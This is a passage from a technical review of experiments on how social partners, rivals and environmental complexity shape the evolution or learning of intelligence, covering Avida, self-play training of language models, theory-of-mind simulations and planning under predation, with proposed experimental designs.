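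The experiment did not vary any ecological factor, since a single resource arrived at a constant rate throughout. The earlier result from Lenski, Ofria and colleagues gives a rough idea of what such a factor could do. With graded rewards and no parasites, EQU, the hardest function, evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The settings differed, so 23 and 17 are not strictly comparable, but a suitable non-social environment can evidently produce EQU too.

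A host that performs EQU is not planning either, because it computes the same function whatever parasites surround it and cannot look ahead. The flexibility that evolved belonged to the lineage. Single mutations that swapped one function for another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites as in hosts that had evolved alone. Hosts that had evolved with parasites readily produced offspring that escaped the current parasites, although no individual host could change its own behaviour to do so. Populations can therefore respond to co-adaptation by evolving faster, without individuals becoming smarter.

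### Predators and prey in Avida

The prey in the experiment by Wagner and colleagues could at least see and move. Prey that had evolved with predators used information from their sensors in more of their instructions, but each group was measured in the worlds where it had evolved, so only one group had predators to look at. Some of the difference could therefore be an immediate reaction to having more to see.

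The tests in worlds without predators largely remove that doubt. Prey that had evolved with predators came to rely more on sight to find food as the run went on. Blinding them to food reduced their fitness by almost 10% at the end of the run, but by only about 1% early on, which was too little to distinguish from zero. Their advantage in direct contests with the other group was also larger when food grew back at a quarter of the usual rate.

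Surprisingly, predators produced better foragers. Wagner and colleagues suggest that prey first evolved ways to detect and flee from predators, and that evolution then reused parts of these abilities for finding food. In a supplementary experiment, they looked for the reverse effect, in which having to find food makes prey better at avoiding predators. Predators made 0.144 successful attacks per thousand instructions on prey that had evolved with food to find, and 0.175 on prey that had evolved without it. They advise caution because the second world also differed in other ways, since prey there gained food simply by moving. If the effect is real, each pressure improves a skill that the other also favours, and a factorial experiment should find a positive interaction. The peer-reviewed version, published in 2020, keeps the main numbers and adds this idea as a hypothesis for further study.

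#### Time-shift tests

When both sides adapt, their current scores are a poor measure of progress. If predators and prey both become twice as good, the number of kills may stay the same. A time-shift test can reveal progress by pairing agents from different moments of the same run. Wagner and colleagues used one to show that both sides had made lasting improvements. Predators from the midpoint of the run had less success against later prey than against earlier prey, and later predators caught midpoint prey more often than earlier predators did.

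For part of the run, prey became harder to catch while their use of sensory information barely changed. Wagner and colleagues call this a "strategy chase", in which prey moved through a series of tactics that were about equally complex. They tracked it by plotting how often prey moved and turned, then adding up the distance each population travelled on the plot. The median distance was 11,222 for populations with predators and 6,399 for those without. Of the 30 populations with predators, 27 settled in a high-movement region of the plot that no population without predators reached. An experimenter who measured only survival could have mistaken this improvement for growing intelligence, and would have missed it entirely by measuring only the use of information.

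#### What the barriers can and cannot show

The layout of the barriers may explain why they had no detectable effect. Even the longest barriers filled less than 2% of the grid in total, and they stood in a fixed, regular pattern with wide gaps. A prey that turned when it was blocked would have lost little food. Scarce food might have been a stronger pressure, but it appeared only in the final contests, not while the prey were evolving.

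The measure of intelligence also doesn't show whether prey can plan, because an instruction that turns the prey whenever a predator is visible counts as much as one that helps it compare two escape routes. The experiment's title credits a chase between predators and prey, but Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine how far the two sides' changes were reciprocal. Runs with frozen predators and with replayed predators would test this. The researchers saved their populations at regular intervals, so someone could add both conditions to the same world with few changes to the setup.

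### Building the switch in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a saved copy of a network (a checkpoint) takes the place of a saved population. Experimenters can build the four conditions as follows.

1. **Co-adapting.** Train the focal agent and its opponent together for 10 million steps, as two separate networks that both learn. Save the opponent every 100,000 steps, which yields a recording of 100 checkpoints. Repeat this with, say, 20 random starting points.
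2. **Replayed.** Start a new focal agent from a different random starting point. Load the opponent's first checkpoint, let the agent learn against it for 100,000 steps, then load the second, and so on. The opponent never learns from these games.
3. **Frozen.** Start another new focal agent and give it one checkpoint throughout, or a fixed set from several recordings. A set is closer to the diverse frozen population that Zaman and colleagues used.
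4. **None.** Remove the opponent and put in obstacles that move and eat but respond to nothing.

Each agent in the replay condition should get its own recording. If all 20 agents face the same one, the experiment samples only one history of opponents, and an odd recording would affect every run. An optional fifth condition uses the same 100 checkpoints but draws one at random for each game. If agents in this condition do as well as those in the replay condition, the order of the opponents didn't matter. To study both pressures, the experimenter runs the four main social conditions in each of the two kinds of environment, which makes eight cells.

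A recording must come from another agent's run, because earlier copies of an agent still depend on what that agent learned. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) trained agents on a card game against current copies of themselves, earlier checkpoints from the same run, or a fixed rule-based player called Smart. Current copies gave the best results. With one learning algorithm, agents trained against them won 90.1% of games against a random player, 64.8% against a greedy one and 43.5% against Smart, compared with 88.7%, 61.6% and 40.6% for agents trained against earlier checkpoints. The paper suggests that older opponents diluted the learning signal, and that their variety might help in longer training. But the checkpoints still responded to the agent's learning after a delay, so the comparison measures the effect of that delay and doesn't show what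 would happen with no response at all.

The opponents in a recording may also be easier for the new agent to beat, because they adapted to a different one. It is better to keep the schedule fixed, record the win rate throughout training and report how far it differs from the win rate in the co-adapting condition. Loading a stronger checkpoint whenever the agent wins too often would make the schedule respond to the agent, which the replayed condition is meant to prevent.

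### How the conditions fail

**Overfitting to a frozen opponent.** An agent that always plays the same fixed opponent may learn only to exploit one of its flaws. Its score against that opponent then rises without improving against unfamiliar ones, so the test has to include opponents from outside training. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) offers a useful model. Its test opponents were programs of adjustable strength, from players that move at random to players that use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations of the game before each move. Agents played 100 games against each opponent, alternating who went first. Ordering the opponents by strength also shows at what level an agent starts to fail. A harsher test is to stop the agent's learning and train a new opponent against it. If the new opponent soon wins nearly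 every game, the agent's strategy has a serious gap.

**Cycling.** Two co-adapting agents can keep changing without getting better, as when one tactic beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. Their current win rates won't reveal it, but a time-shift test will. Here are two imaginary results for a late agent:

| Pattern | Win rate against early opponents | Against middle opponents | Against late opponents |
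|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting progress | 85% | 70% | 50% |
| Cycling | 30% | 70% | 50% |

Both agents tie with their current opponents and beat slightly older ones, so only matches against early opponents show a difference between them. The test must therefore include opponents from much earlier stages. It should also use agents from many stages on both sides, because a comparison with a single stage may miss a short cycle.

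One possible remedy is to keep some old checkpoints among a learning agent's opponents. The parasites in Avida had a similar effect: they could still infect hosts of earlier types, so hosts gained nothing by going back to an old function. However, the Big 2 results suggest that keeping old checkpoints can slow learning when training is short.

If one side becomes much stronger than the other, both may stop learning. Many learning rules reinforce an action only if it leads to a better result than the agent's recent average. An agent that loses every game, or wins every game, always gets its average result, so none of its actions are reinforced. In digital evolution, the weaker side may die out. The parasites did so in 12 of the co-adapting runs, nearly always after the hosts had evolved a function of complexity 4 or 5.

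The experimenter should record win rates throughout training and look for long stretches near 0% or 100%. If she finds one, she can put in an older, weaker opponent and see whether learning resumes. She can also add a safeguard, such as Wagner and colleagues' rule that attacks fail when prey become scarce. If she does, she should report how often it was active, because the experiment doesn't test unrestricted co-adaptation during those periods.

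### Self-play and fixed opponents in language models

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on games and compared self-play with fixed opponents, mainly to see whether the benefits carry over to other tasks, such as mathematics. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on noughts and crosses, a very small version of poker and a trading game. One model played both sides and received a reward only at the end of each game.

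The main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Its average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although training included no such problems. The abstract describes this gain of 10.5 percentage points as "up to 10%". The same model reached 39.7% when it was trained instead to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model. Models with more prior training gained much less. One instruction-tuned model went from 23.9% to 25.9%, and one already trained to reason went from 60.4% to 61.8%.

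*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial check by starting from Qwen3-4B, a model that could already reason, and using SPIRAL as a baseline for its own self-play method. On a different set of tests, SPIRAL raised the average score from 60.7% to 63.8%, and the MARSHAL model, trained on three games, reached 62.8%. These gains of two to three points are smaller than the ten-point gain in the untuned model. Much of that larger gain may therefore come from learning to write out reasoning in a usable form, which other kinds of training can also teach.

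#### The comparison with fixed opponents

Liu and colleagues also trained models against three fixed opponents: one that moved at random, and two language models from other developers, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Performance collapsed in training against the random opponent. Training against either language model improved performance at first, but it then levelled off below the results of self-play. The paper reports win rates at three points in training to explain these results.

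| Training step | Fixed-opponent training: wins against Gemini | Self-play: wins against itself 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the first model was exploiting Gemini's weaknesses, while the second faced a challenge that grew with it. The win rates don't support either conclusion. The first model's rise from 0% to 62.5% could also reflect real improvement, and only tests against other opponents could distinguish the two explanations. A model that plays a slightly older copy of itself will win about half its games whether it is improving, cycling or not changing. The better evidence for self-play is that it led to higher scores on the reasoning tests.

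Even there, the two conditions differed in more than the opponent's response. The fixed opponents were not frozen copies of the learner. They were different models with their own style of play, and Gemini was far too strong at the start. The learning rule shows why that matters. For each game and each side, it keeps a running average b of the rewards R and reinforces a game's moves in proportion to A:

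b ← 0.95b + 0.05R, A = R − b

A loss counts as −1, so a model that loses every game has an average close to −1. A is then close to zero, and the model learns almost nothing from its defeats. A model in self-play starts against an equal and gets a useful signal at once. Self-play can also supply twice as much training data from the same number of games, because it uses both players' moves, whereas a fixed opponent's moves aren't used for training. Finally, the reasoning test results are a single number per model, with no indication of how much they would vary across repeated training runs.

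When Liu and colleagues left out the separate running average for each side, the models in self-play gradually stopped writing out any reasoning, and their mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. Someone who had run only that version might have concluded that competition discourages reasoning. A result about social pressure should therefore hold for more than one learning rule.

*Search Self-play* (2025) comes closer to a clean switch because every condition has both a proposer, which sets tasks, and a solver, which tries to complete them. The experiment trained both together, only the solver, or only the proposer, and training both gave the highest average score. Against a fixed proposer, the solver's reward quickly levelled off near 0.9, leaving it little to learn. This is a good reason to let the tasks get harder, but it doesn't show that they have to respond to this particular solver.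 Comparing a live proposer with one replayed from another run, which would also set changing tasks, would show whether they do.

The choice of fixed opponent can also matter a great deal. *GIFT* (2026) trained a small model on noughts and crosses against either Gemini-2.5-Flash or Qwen3-14B. Its success rate in the game was 46% after training against Gemini-2.5-Flash and 75% after training against Qwen3-14B. The effect on general tests was smaller and went in both directions; in mathematics, for example, the model scored 25.8% after training against Gemini-2.5-Flash and 22.4% after training against Qwen3-14B. A study that compared self-play with training against a poorly chosen opponent could therefore greatly overstate the advantage of self-play in the game. The comparison would be fairer if the fixed opponents were frozen copies of the learner's own kind, taken from several stages of training.

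These studies come nearer to planning than the Avida experiments, because a language model can write down the options it considers. In the poker game, a model trained by Liu and colleagues compared what it would lose by folding with what it would lose by calling, and chose the smaller loss. They had another language model look for such patterns in 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematical problems. Late in training, this second model found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. They made this count only for self-play training, so it doesn't show that adaptive opponents were the cause. The trained model also may not have used its written comparison to choose its move, which direct tests of planning would need to check.

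## Changing whether other agents help, exploit or compete

The parasites in Avida took processing time from their hosts. Other agents can adapt just as readily but give their hosts processing time instead. An experiment with either kind has a "social" condition, so an experimenter who adds other agents also needs to set how they affect each other, because that choice can reverse the result.

### Helpful partners in place of parasites

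In *Endosymbiotic mutualism can constrain host diversity and evolved complexity*, Kelley, Hillary and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison of hosts with and without parasites and added mutualists, which live inside a host and help it. They used Symbulation, a digital-evolution platform in which up to 10,000 hosts compete for space and each host holds at most one partner. Hosts and partners performed the same nine logic functions as in Avida, with complexities from 1 to 5. An organism could perform only one type of function in its life, and a partner affected its host only if both performed the same function. A matching parasite took 75% of its host's processing time. A matching mutualist gave its host 75% of its own processing time, and the program multiplied that amount by four.

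Each condition had 50 populations, all starting with the simple function NOT. In one environment, every function earned the same reward. In the other, rewards rose with a function's complexity, from 1 for the simplest functions to 16 for EQU.

| Rewards | No partners | Parasites | Mutualists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | No gain in complexity | EQU in 16 of 50 runs | No gain in complexity |
| Rising with complexity | Complexity 4 or 5 in every run | Complexity 4 or 5 in every run, EQU in 7 | No gain in 48 of 50 runs |

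With equal rewards, parasites made hosts more complex. Mutualists could not have made them less complex, because the hosts started at the minimum. With rising rewards, hosts became complex without any partners, but mutualists prevented this. Parasites added little here, partly because hosts drove them extinct in 36 of the 50 runs. The environments also differed in the amount of resource needed to reproduce (1 unit in one, 256 in the other), so this was not a clean factorial design, and the strong interaction in the table may not be due to rewards alone.

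Lack of time doesn't explain the mutualist result. With equal rewards, hosts with mutualists went through about 28,000 generations, compared with 8,600 for hosts with parasites.

A little arithmetic does explain it. If a mutualist donates a share d of its processing time and the program multiplies the gift by s, its host runs at 1 + ds times its normal speed. In the standard setting that is 1 + 0.75 × 4, or four times. A host that switches to a function of complexity 2 earns twice as much each time it performs the function, but it loses its partner's help and runs at a quarter of the speed, so its income halves. A function of complexity 3 earns four times as much, which at best breaks even. Only a jump straight to complexity 4 or 5 would pay. Kelley and colleagues varied d and s separately, and their counts follow the combined speed closely:

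| Share donated (d) | Multiplier (s) | Host's speed with a partner | Populations stuck at the starting complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0 of 50 |
| 75% | 1 | 1.75 times | 6 of 50 |
| 25% | 4 | 2 times | 9 of 50 |
| 75% | 2 | 2.5 times | 14 of 50 |
| 50% | 4 | 3 times | 50 of 50 |

Doubling the rewards for all but the simplest functions also let the hosts become more complex in all but two populations. Complexity rose at once when the experimenters removed the mutualists, whether they did so a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. In the Avida experiment, by contrast, hosts cured of their parasites ended up simpler than those that kept them.

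When hosts could perform several functions, mutualists no longer held them back. Hosts kept NOT, which their partners required, and added complex functions. Mutualists had therefore held hosts back only because a host could not gain another function without losing NOT, and with it the partner's help. This is a penalty on change, which is different from the idea that a helpful partner makes thinking unnecessary.

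### Partners that may cheat

Many social situations fall between help and exploitation, because each agent gains if both cooperate but can gain more by cheating. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) studied two games of this type. They evolved populations of 50 small neural networks. Each network had up to 10 cognitive nodes to process information and up to 10 memory nodes to carry information over from earlier rounds, and every node reduced the network's fitness. The researchers ran each game 10 times, with each run lasting 50,000 generations.

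The games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the repeated snowdrift game. In both, each player cooperates or defects in every round, and the order of the payoffs makes the difference:

| Outcome for one player | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| It defects, its partner cooperates | Best | Best |
| Both cooperate | Second | Second |
| Both defect | Third | Worst |
| It cooperates, its partner defects | Worst | Third |

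In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a higher score whatever the partner does. In the snowdrift game, the best reply is the opposite of the partner's move. Repetition gives a player a reason to remember how its partner behaved.

McNally and colleagues measured selection for intelligence as the covariance between fitness and the number of nodes:

Selection = Cov(w, z) = mean(wz) − mean(w) × mean(z)

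where z is a network's node count and w its fitness divided by the population average. Suppose two networks have 2 nodes and a fitness of 0.8, and two have 6 nodes and a fitness of 1.2. The mean of wz is 4.4 and the product of the means is 4, so selection is 0.4. If offspring resemble their parents, the average network gains 0.4 nodes in the next generation. The covariance separates selection from mutation, which can also add nodes. Since every node has a cost, it is positive only when larger networks play well enough to recover that cost.

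Selection was strongest when cooperation was beginning to spread. An illustration with three simple strategies helps to explain why. Take the usual textbook payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma (5, 3, 1 and 0, from best to worst) and games of 10 rounds. One strategy always defects, one always cooperates, and a "copier" cooperates in the opening round and then repeats its partner's last move, for which it needs memory. Before any cost for nodes, their average scores are:

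| Population | Always defects | Always cooperates | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all defectors | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Half defectors, half copiers | 12 | 15 | 19.5 |
| Nearly all copiers | 14 | 30 | 30 |

Memory helps an agent in a mixed population, where it has to treat some partners differently from others. It doesn't help among defectors, because every partner defects. Among copiers, an agent that always cooperates does just as well and avoids the penalty for a memory node. As agents get better at telling partners apart, they change the conditions that other agents face. McNally and colleagues found that intelligent strategies could themselves select for more intelligence, which they call a Machiavellian arms race.

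The abstract presents the result as support for the social intelligence hypothesis. The result shows that cooperative dilemmas can be enough to favour larger networks even when size is penalised. But the experiment had no ecological condition, so it cannot show whether social pressure favours larger networks more than, say, scattered food would. It also had no condition in which partners shared all their interests, so the result concerns cooperation that can fail. Node count limits what a network can do but doesn't show what it does. A network with no memory nodes cannot respond to its partner's past behaviour, but one with ten may not use them. The copier does very well in the mixed population without considering future consequences.

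### Smaller networks in company

If partners can share the work, an agent might manage with a smaller brain. Human brains seem to have shrunk in the Neolithic period, when people began to live in larger settlements, though the size of the reduction is disputed. In *Shrunken Social Brains?*, Reséndiz-Benhumea, Sangati and colleagues (2021) explored how that might happen, using simulated robots with either two or three neurons. Robots of each brain size evolved either alone or in pairs that could hear each other's sounds, with 10 runs of 2,000 generations in each of the four conditions.

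The robots had no task. Selection directly favoured neural entropy, a measure of how evenly a network's activity spreads over its possible states:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of time spent in each state. A network that stays in one state scores 0, and one that divides its time equally among four scores 2 bits.

Pairing the robots raised entropy, and so did adding a third neuron, with no detectable interaction between the two. Two-neuron robots in pairs did not differ significantly from three-neuron robots alone (p = 0.79). Pairing therefore roughly made up for the missing neuron, though with 10 runs in each group, this result doesn't establish that the two groups were equal.

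Reséndiz-Benhumea and colleagues also estimated the embedding dimension of one neuron's activity in the best robots from each run, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to account for that activity. Two neurons in isolation can produce a dimension of at most two. In paired robots with two neurons, the average was above two and higher than in solitary robots with three neurons. It fell below two when the researchers tested the paired robots alone.

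They interpret these results in two ways. In the first, "doing more with less", a small brain in reliable company supports activity as complex as a larger brain's. In the second, "smart phone, dumb user", company reduces what the brain can do by itself, which fits the low dimension in solitary tests. They conclude that both can be true, since a network can become simpler while its activity in company becomes more complex.

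Interpreting the result as "doing more with less" requires care, because a paired robot's activity depends on its partner's neurons and on how both bodies move. High-dimensional activity may therefore be a property of the pair, without showing that either robot computes more. The solitary robots also received no input. In earlier work by the same group, a robot that evolved beside an unresponsive partner could also reach high complexity, so a varied signal may be enough to produce it. Selection scored each pair as a unit and never separated its members, so the experiment tests only an ideal partner, one that is always the same and has no reason to cheat. Reséndiz-Benhumea and colleagues accept that unpredictable partners might require a larger brain.

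### How deeply it pays to reason about another mind

Node counts and entropy are poor measures of what an agent infers about others. Some simulations vary this directly by giving agents different orders of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. A zero-order agent expects others to do what they have usually done. A first-order agent works out what a zero-order opponent would expect it to do, a second-order agent works out what a first-order opponent would expect, and so on.

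Rock-paper-scissors shows the steps. Suppose both players have mostly played rock.

- A zero-order agent expects rock and plays paper.
- A first-order agent reasons that its opponent expects rock and will play paper, so it plays scissors.
- A second-order agent reasons that its opponent expects it to play paper and will play scissors, so it plays rock.
- A third-order agent reasons one step further and arrives back at paper.

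*How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) tested agents that can reason about their opponent's reasoning in four games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Each agent tracked its confidence in each order of reasoning and lowered it after wrong predictions. It gained confidence in a higher order only when that order was right and the lower ones were wrong, so a second-order agent could behave like a first-order one if that worked better. In rock-paper-scissors, each agent played 20 games against an opponent one order below it, and the experimenters averaged the results of 500 such trials for each combination of the two players' learning speeds.

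First-order agents beat zero-order opponents at nearly all learning speeds, and second-order agents beat first-order opponents by almost as much. Third-order agents had only a small advantage over second-order ones, and fourth-order agents had none over third-order ones. The advantage of third-order agents was still small in a version with five possible moves instead of three, which suggests that the limit doesn't arise just because three moves allow only three different predictions.

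De Weerd and colleagues tested the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis and found partial support for it. In competition, an agent gained by looking one step further than its rival, but only up to about two steps. The experimenters assigned each agent's number of steps instead of letting it evolve, and they did not include a cooperative game for comparison.

#### Competition and coordination compared

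Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, made that comparison. They took agents of orders 0 to 4 and let each of the 25 pairings play 512 rounds, repeated 500 times, of two games. In "hide and seek", one player wins what the other loses. In "battle of the sexes", both lose unless they coordinate, though each prefers a different way of doing so. They then used the average scores in a model of selection where a type spreads if it does better than the population as a whole:

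Rate of change of xₖ = xₖ (fₖ − f̄)

Here xₖ is the share of agents of order k, fₖ is their average score, and f̄ is the average score of all agents. The model included no penalty for deeper reasoning.

Under pure competition, the zero-order agents died out first, then the first-order agents, and so on until only order 4 remained. Under pure coordination, the population settled on a mixture of orders 1 and 2. Competition favoured deeper reasoning because agents in hide and seek, the competitive game, lost to anyone who reasoned more deeply than they did. In battle of the sexes, the coordination game, first-order agents did best when their partner reasoned more deeply, and agents gained nothing by going beyond order 2. A more skilled partner made up for a less skilled one, an effect that also appears in models fitted to human brain growth.

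This is the closest existing test of whether help and rivalry select for different depths of reasoning, and its results suggest that they do, but it depends on strong assumptions. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a theory of mind*, point out that its agents update their beliefs perfectly, unlike people, and that an earlier model by Stahl found no advantage in being smarter. Order 4 also won partly because order 5 was not available. Agents still needed to model others when coordinating, since zero-order agents died out there too.

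#### Cases that don't fit a simple contrast

Competition can favour agents that reason little about their rivals. Lenaerts and colleagues evolved agents in the Centipede Game, where two players take turns either to take the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or to pass. When each pass made the pot grow, selection favoured agents that reasoned a few steps about each other. When the pot stayed the same size, so that one player's gain was the other's loss, selection favoured agents that reasoned little or not at all. This is plausibly because waiting gains nothing when the pot is fixed, so taking early is a good move against almost anyone and there is no benefit in predicting the rival.

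Cooperation can also reward reasoning. *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind* (2020) put planning agents in a cooking game where teams earned more for serving a dish sooner. Teams did better when their members inferred each other's goals, and the benefit grew faster than the number of members who did so. These agents had the same goal but still needed to know who was fetching which ingredient. By contrast, *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) cites cooperative counting tasks in which partners can do well by following an established routine, without continuing to think about each other, as long as the rules and partners stay the same.

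Reasoning about other agents also helps in games with mixed motives. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014) found that first- and second-order reasoning both helped in a trading simulation, with diminishing returns beyond second order. *Negotiating with other minds* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2017) found that in a negotiation game, first-order reasoning brought little benefit, but second-order reasoning brought a large one because it let agents consider how their offers would reveal their interests.

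### Separating shared interests from predictability

These results fit together if the demand on an agent depends on both how much it gains by predicting the other agent and how hard that agent is to predict. A rival that adapts tends to raise both, because it profits from the agent's mistakes and from being hard to predict. A reliable partner is easier to predict because it gains from being predictable. When some partners may cheat, an agent has to distinguish them from those that won't, which would explain why McNally and colleagues found selection for larger networks in what they called cooperation. The results for parasites and mutualists fit more loosely because the hosts predicted nothing, but parasites did penalise hosts for staying the same, and mutualists penalised them for changing.

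None of the experiments tests this account, because they vary interests and predictability together or don't measure predictability. Two agents and two food sites would be enough for a test. In each round, both agents choose a site without seeing the other's choice. In both versions of the task, the partner scores when they choose the same site. In the "meeting" version, the focal agent also scores when they choose the same site, so their interests agree. In the "avoiding" version, the focal agent scores when they choose different sites, so their interests conflict.

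With a frozen partner, the two versions are equally difficult. An agent that guesses gets half the points in either, and an agent that knows where its partner will go can get all of them. Both versions should use the same set of frozen partners, with routines complicated enough to take some learning. Differences between meeting and avoiding should then appear only when the partner adapts:

| Partner | Meeting | Avoiding |
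|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Reference level of demand | Same as for meeting |
| Adapts, same partner throughout | Below the reference | Above the reference |
| Adapts, unfamiliar partner in each game | Above meeting with the same partner | Above the reference |

If meeting and avoiding differ even with frozen partners, something in the rewards causes the difference, and the partner's response isn't needed to explain it. If meeting a familiar partner that adapts requires as much of an agent as avoiding one, the account based on the partner's response is wrong.

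To measure demand, the experimenter can apply a small penalty for each node, as McNally and colleagues did, and record the size at which networks settle. She should also hide the partner's earlier moves from trained agents and see how far their scores fall, since a large network may store those moves without using them. Scores alone would not show whether an agent reasons about its partner. In *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems*, a model that had only learned statistical patterns from human games did about as well in a trading game as one that explicitly reasoned about its partner.

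In the avoiding condition, an agent can get half the points against any opponent, however clever, by choosing at random, without modelling it. If both sides discover this, they will have less need to model each other, although their interests still conflict. The experimenter can make this less likely by using networks that always give the same output for the same input and memory, but should still check the choices for randomness.

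Helpful partners also bring in more food, and wealth alone may change what evolves. In the meeting version, some solitary agents should therefore receive the same average income as agents with partners, regardless of what they choose. The mutualist experiment could use a similar control by giving hosts the extra processing time unconditionally. If they then evolved complex functions, this would show that the need to match a partner had held them back, rather than the extra resources. Running the whole design once with fixed food sites and once with changing ones would add the ecological factor. It would also show whether a reliable partner still lowers the demand when the two agents can't settle on a permanent routine.

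## Changing how varied and how cluttered the environment is

A "varied environment" can mean one where food sites move, a set of many different maps, or a single map with a complicated layout. Each places different demands on an agent, but experiments often change several of them at once.

It also helps to keep planning apart from learning. An agent with a complete map can plan a route through a place it has never visited without learning anything. An agent that tries two food sites and returns to the better one has learned something, but it need not have looked ahead. A fixed habit requires neither ability. Other things being equal, these are the effects to expect:

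| Change in the environment | Fixed habits | Learning within a lifetime | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| More distinct environments | Lose value once no single routine works in most of them | Gains value if the agent stays in each one long enough to use what it learns | Gains value if the agent can see or learn the layout |
| More obstacles | Work on open ground and where there are few routes | Gains value if the agent has to remember what it can't see | Is most valuable between these extremes |
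| Faster change | Lose value unless one response is good enough on average | Gains value, then loses it when lessons go out of date too soon | Gains value if the agent can foresee what the change will do |
| Less predictable change | Gain value because information is less reliable | Loses value | Loses value as forecasts fail |

### Where planning beats habit

*Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) simulated prey that had to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety. The prey always started in the same cell and headed for the same goal, at least 14 moves away. The predator started at a random point and moved about 1.5 times as fast as the prey. It never learned, but chased the prey 75% of the time and moved at random otherwise.

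The experiment compared prey that planned their moves with prey that followed habits. Before each move, planning prey used Monte Carlo tree search to simulate their own possible moves and the predator's likely replies. Prey with habits picked a complete route from a list of routes that had brought planning prey to safety, favouring those that had worked well before. They then followed it to the end whatever the predator did.

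In open terrain, Mugan and MacIver varied how far the prey could see, from one to five cells. Prey that planned survived more often when they could see further, and simulating more possible futures helped them more at long range. But prey that relied on habit did about as well as those that planned at all five ranges. Nearly all the successful routes followed the walls, so the prey could reuse them without paying much attention to the predator.

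In a second set of simulations, only obstacles limited the prey's view. Mugan and MacIver measured clutter as entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of blocked cells. They generated 20 random maps at each of ten levels, from 0.0 to 0.9, and ran 50 trials from each of five predator positions on every map. Converting entropy back into blocked cells makes the levels easier to picture:

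| Clutter | Entropy | Cells blocked | Survival with planning, compared with habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.0–0.3 | 0–5% | No detectable difference |
| Medium | 0.4–0.6 | 8–15% | Higher (p < 0.0001) |
| High | 0.7–0.9 | 19–32% | No detectable difference |

In medium clutter, the best route depended on what the predator did. Planning prey hid behind obstacles or lured the predator out of the way, which prey with fixed routes could not do. The maps where planning paid had patches of open ground among clusters of obstacles, much like a savanna. (The barriers in Avida, which filled less than 2% of the grid, would count as low clutter on this scale.)

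The effect of clutter also depended on how far agents could see. When Mugan and MacIver limited sight to between one and five cells on the maps with the most varied routes, planning did no better than habit had done with unlimited sight (p = 0.28). An experimenter who adds obstacles but lets agents see only the neighbouring cells may therefore wrongly conclude that clutter has no effect.

In a further test, prey followed habits in poorly connected areas and planned only when they entered well-connected ones, where many routes were open. On complex maps, their survival did not differ significantly from that of prey that planned throughout (p = 0.09). Tests for planning should therefore include places where a confined path opens up, because an agent may rely on habit everywhere else.

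#### The value of planning and its emergence

The experimenters gave the prey a planning algorithm, a complete map, and an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves. The study therefore measures how much planning helps an agent that can already plan. It does not test whether evolution or training would produce planning in such terrain. That depends partly on the resources planning requires and on whether partial versions of the ability are useful, and the study varied neither.

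The comparison with habit may also overstate the value of looking ahead, because some of the advantage in medium clutter could come from reacting to the predator instead of following a fixed route. Prey can do that without planning, by turning away whenever the predator comes close. But prey that simulated only 100 states also reacted to the predator, and raising the number to 5,000 helped most in medium clutter. Deeper search therefore seems to have had some value of its own.

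Two later studies used live mice. *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning* (Espinosa, Wink and colleagues, 2022) found that a faster planning algorithm could match mice at evading a robot predator. Planning is therefore enough for performance at that level, though mice may achieve it in another way. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) compared mice with agents trained by reinforcement learning. About 70% of the mouse trajectories followed walls, and mice often waited and watched. The agents took direct paths, and the places the two groups visited overlapped by only 20.9%. So training agents in a setting with a predator doesn't necessarily produce the behaviour that animals show there. But the difference doesn't show which group planned, because mice may follow walls out of habit rather than by planning.

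#### Larger maps

Map size is another part of the layout. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) evolved neural networks on grids ranging from 64 by 64 to 1,024 by 1,024 cells. The agents had no assigned task. They reproduced if they collected enough resources and died if they ran out of water or energy. Agents with a compass evolved to make long trips inland to gather resources, and did so more reliably on larger maps.

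This result can't be attributed to map size alone, because the starting population grew in proportion to the area, so larger maps also had more competitors and more mutations. An experiment could compare one large map with many small, disconnected maps that hold the same total number of agents. The networks also had no memory, so they couldn't learn during their lives or carry a plan from one step to the next.

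### When learning within a lifetime pays

An environment can differ from one lifetime to the next in ways that an agent cannot see in advance. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, asked when it is worth finding out. They used a two-armed bandit, a task named after slot machines, which works as follows:

1. At the start of each lifetime, a random draw sets the average payoff μ of a risky arm. The draw comes from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σₚ. A safe arm always pays 0.
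2. The agent has T pulls in its lifetime. Each pull of the risky arm pays μ plus random noise with standard deviation σₗ.
3. The agent can try the risky arm n times and use the results to estimate μ.
4. It then uses whichever arm looks better for the remaining T − n pulls.

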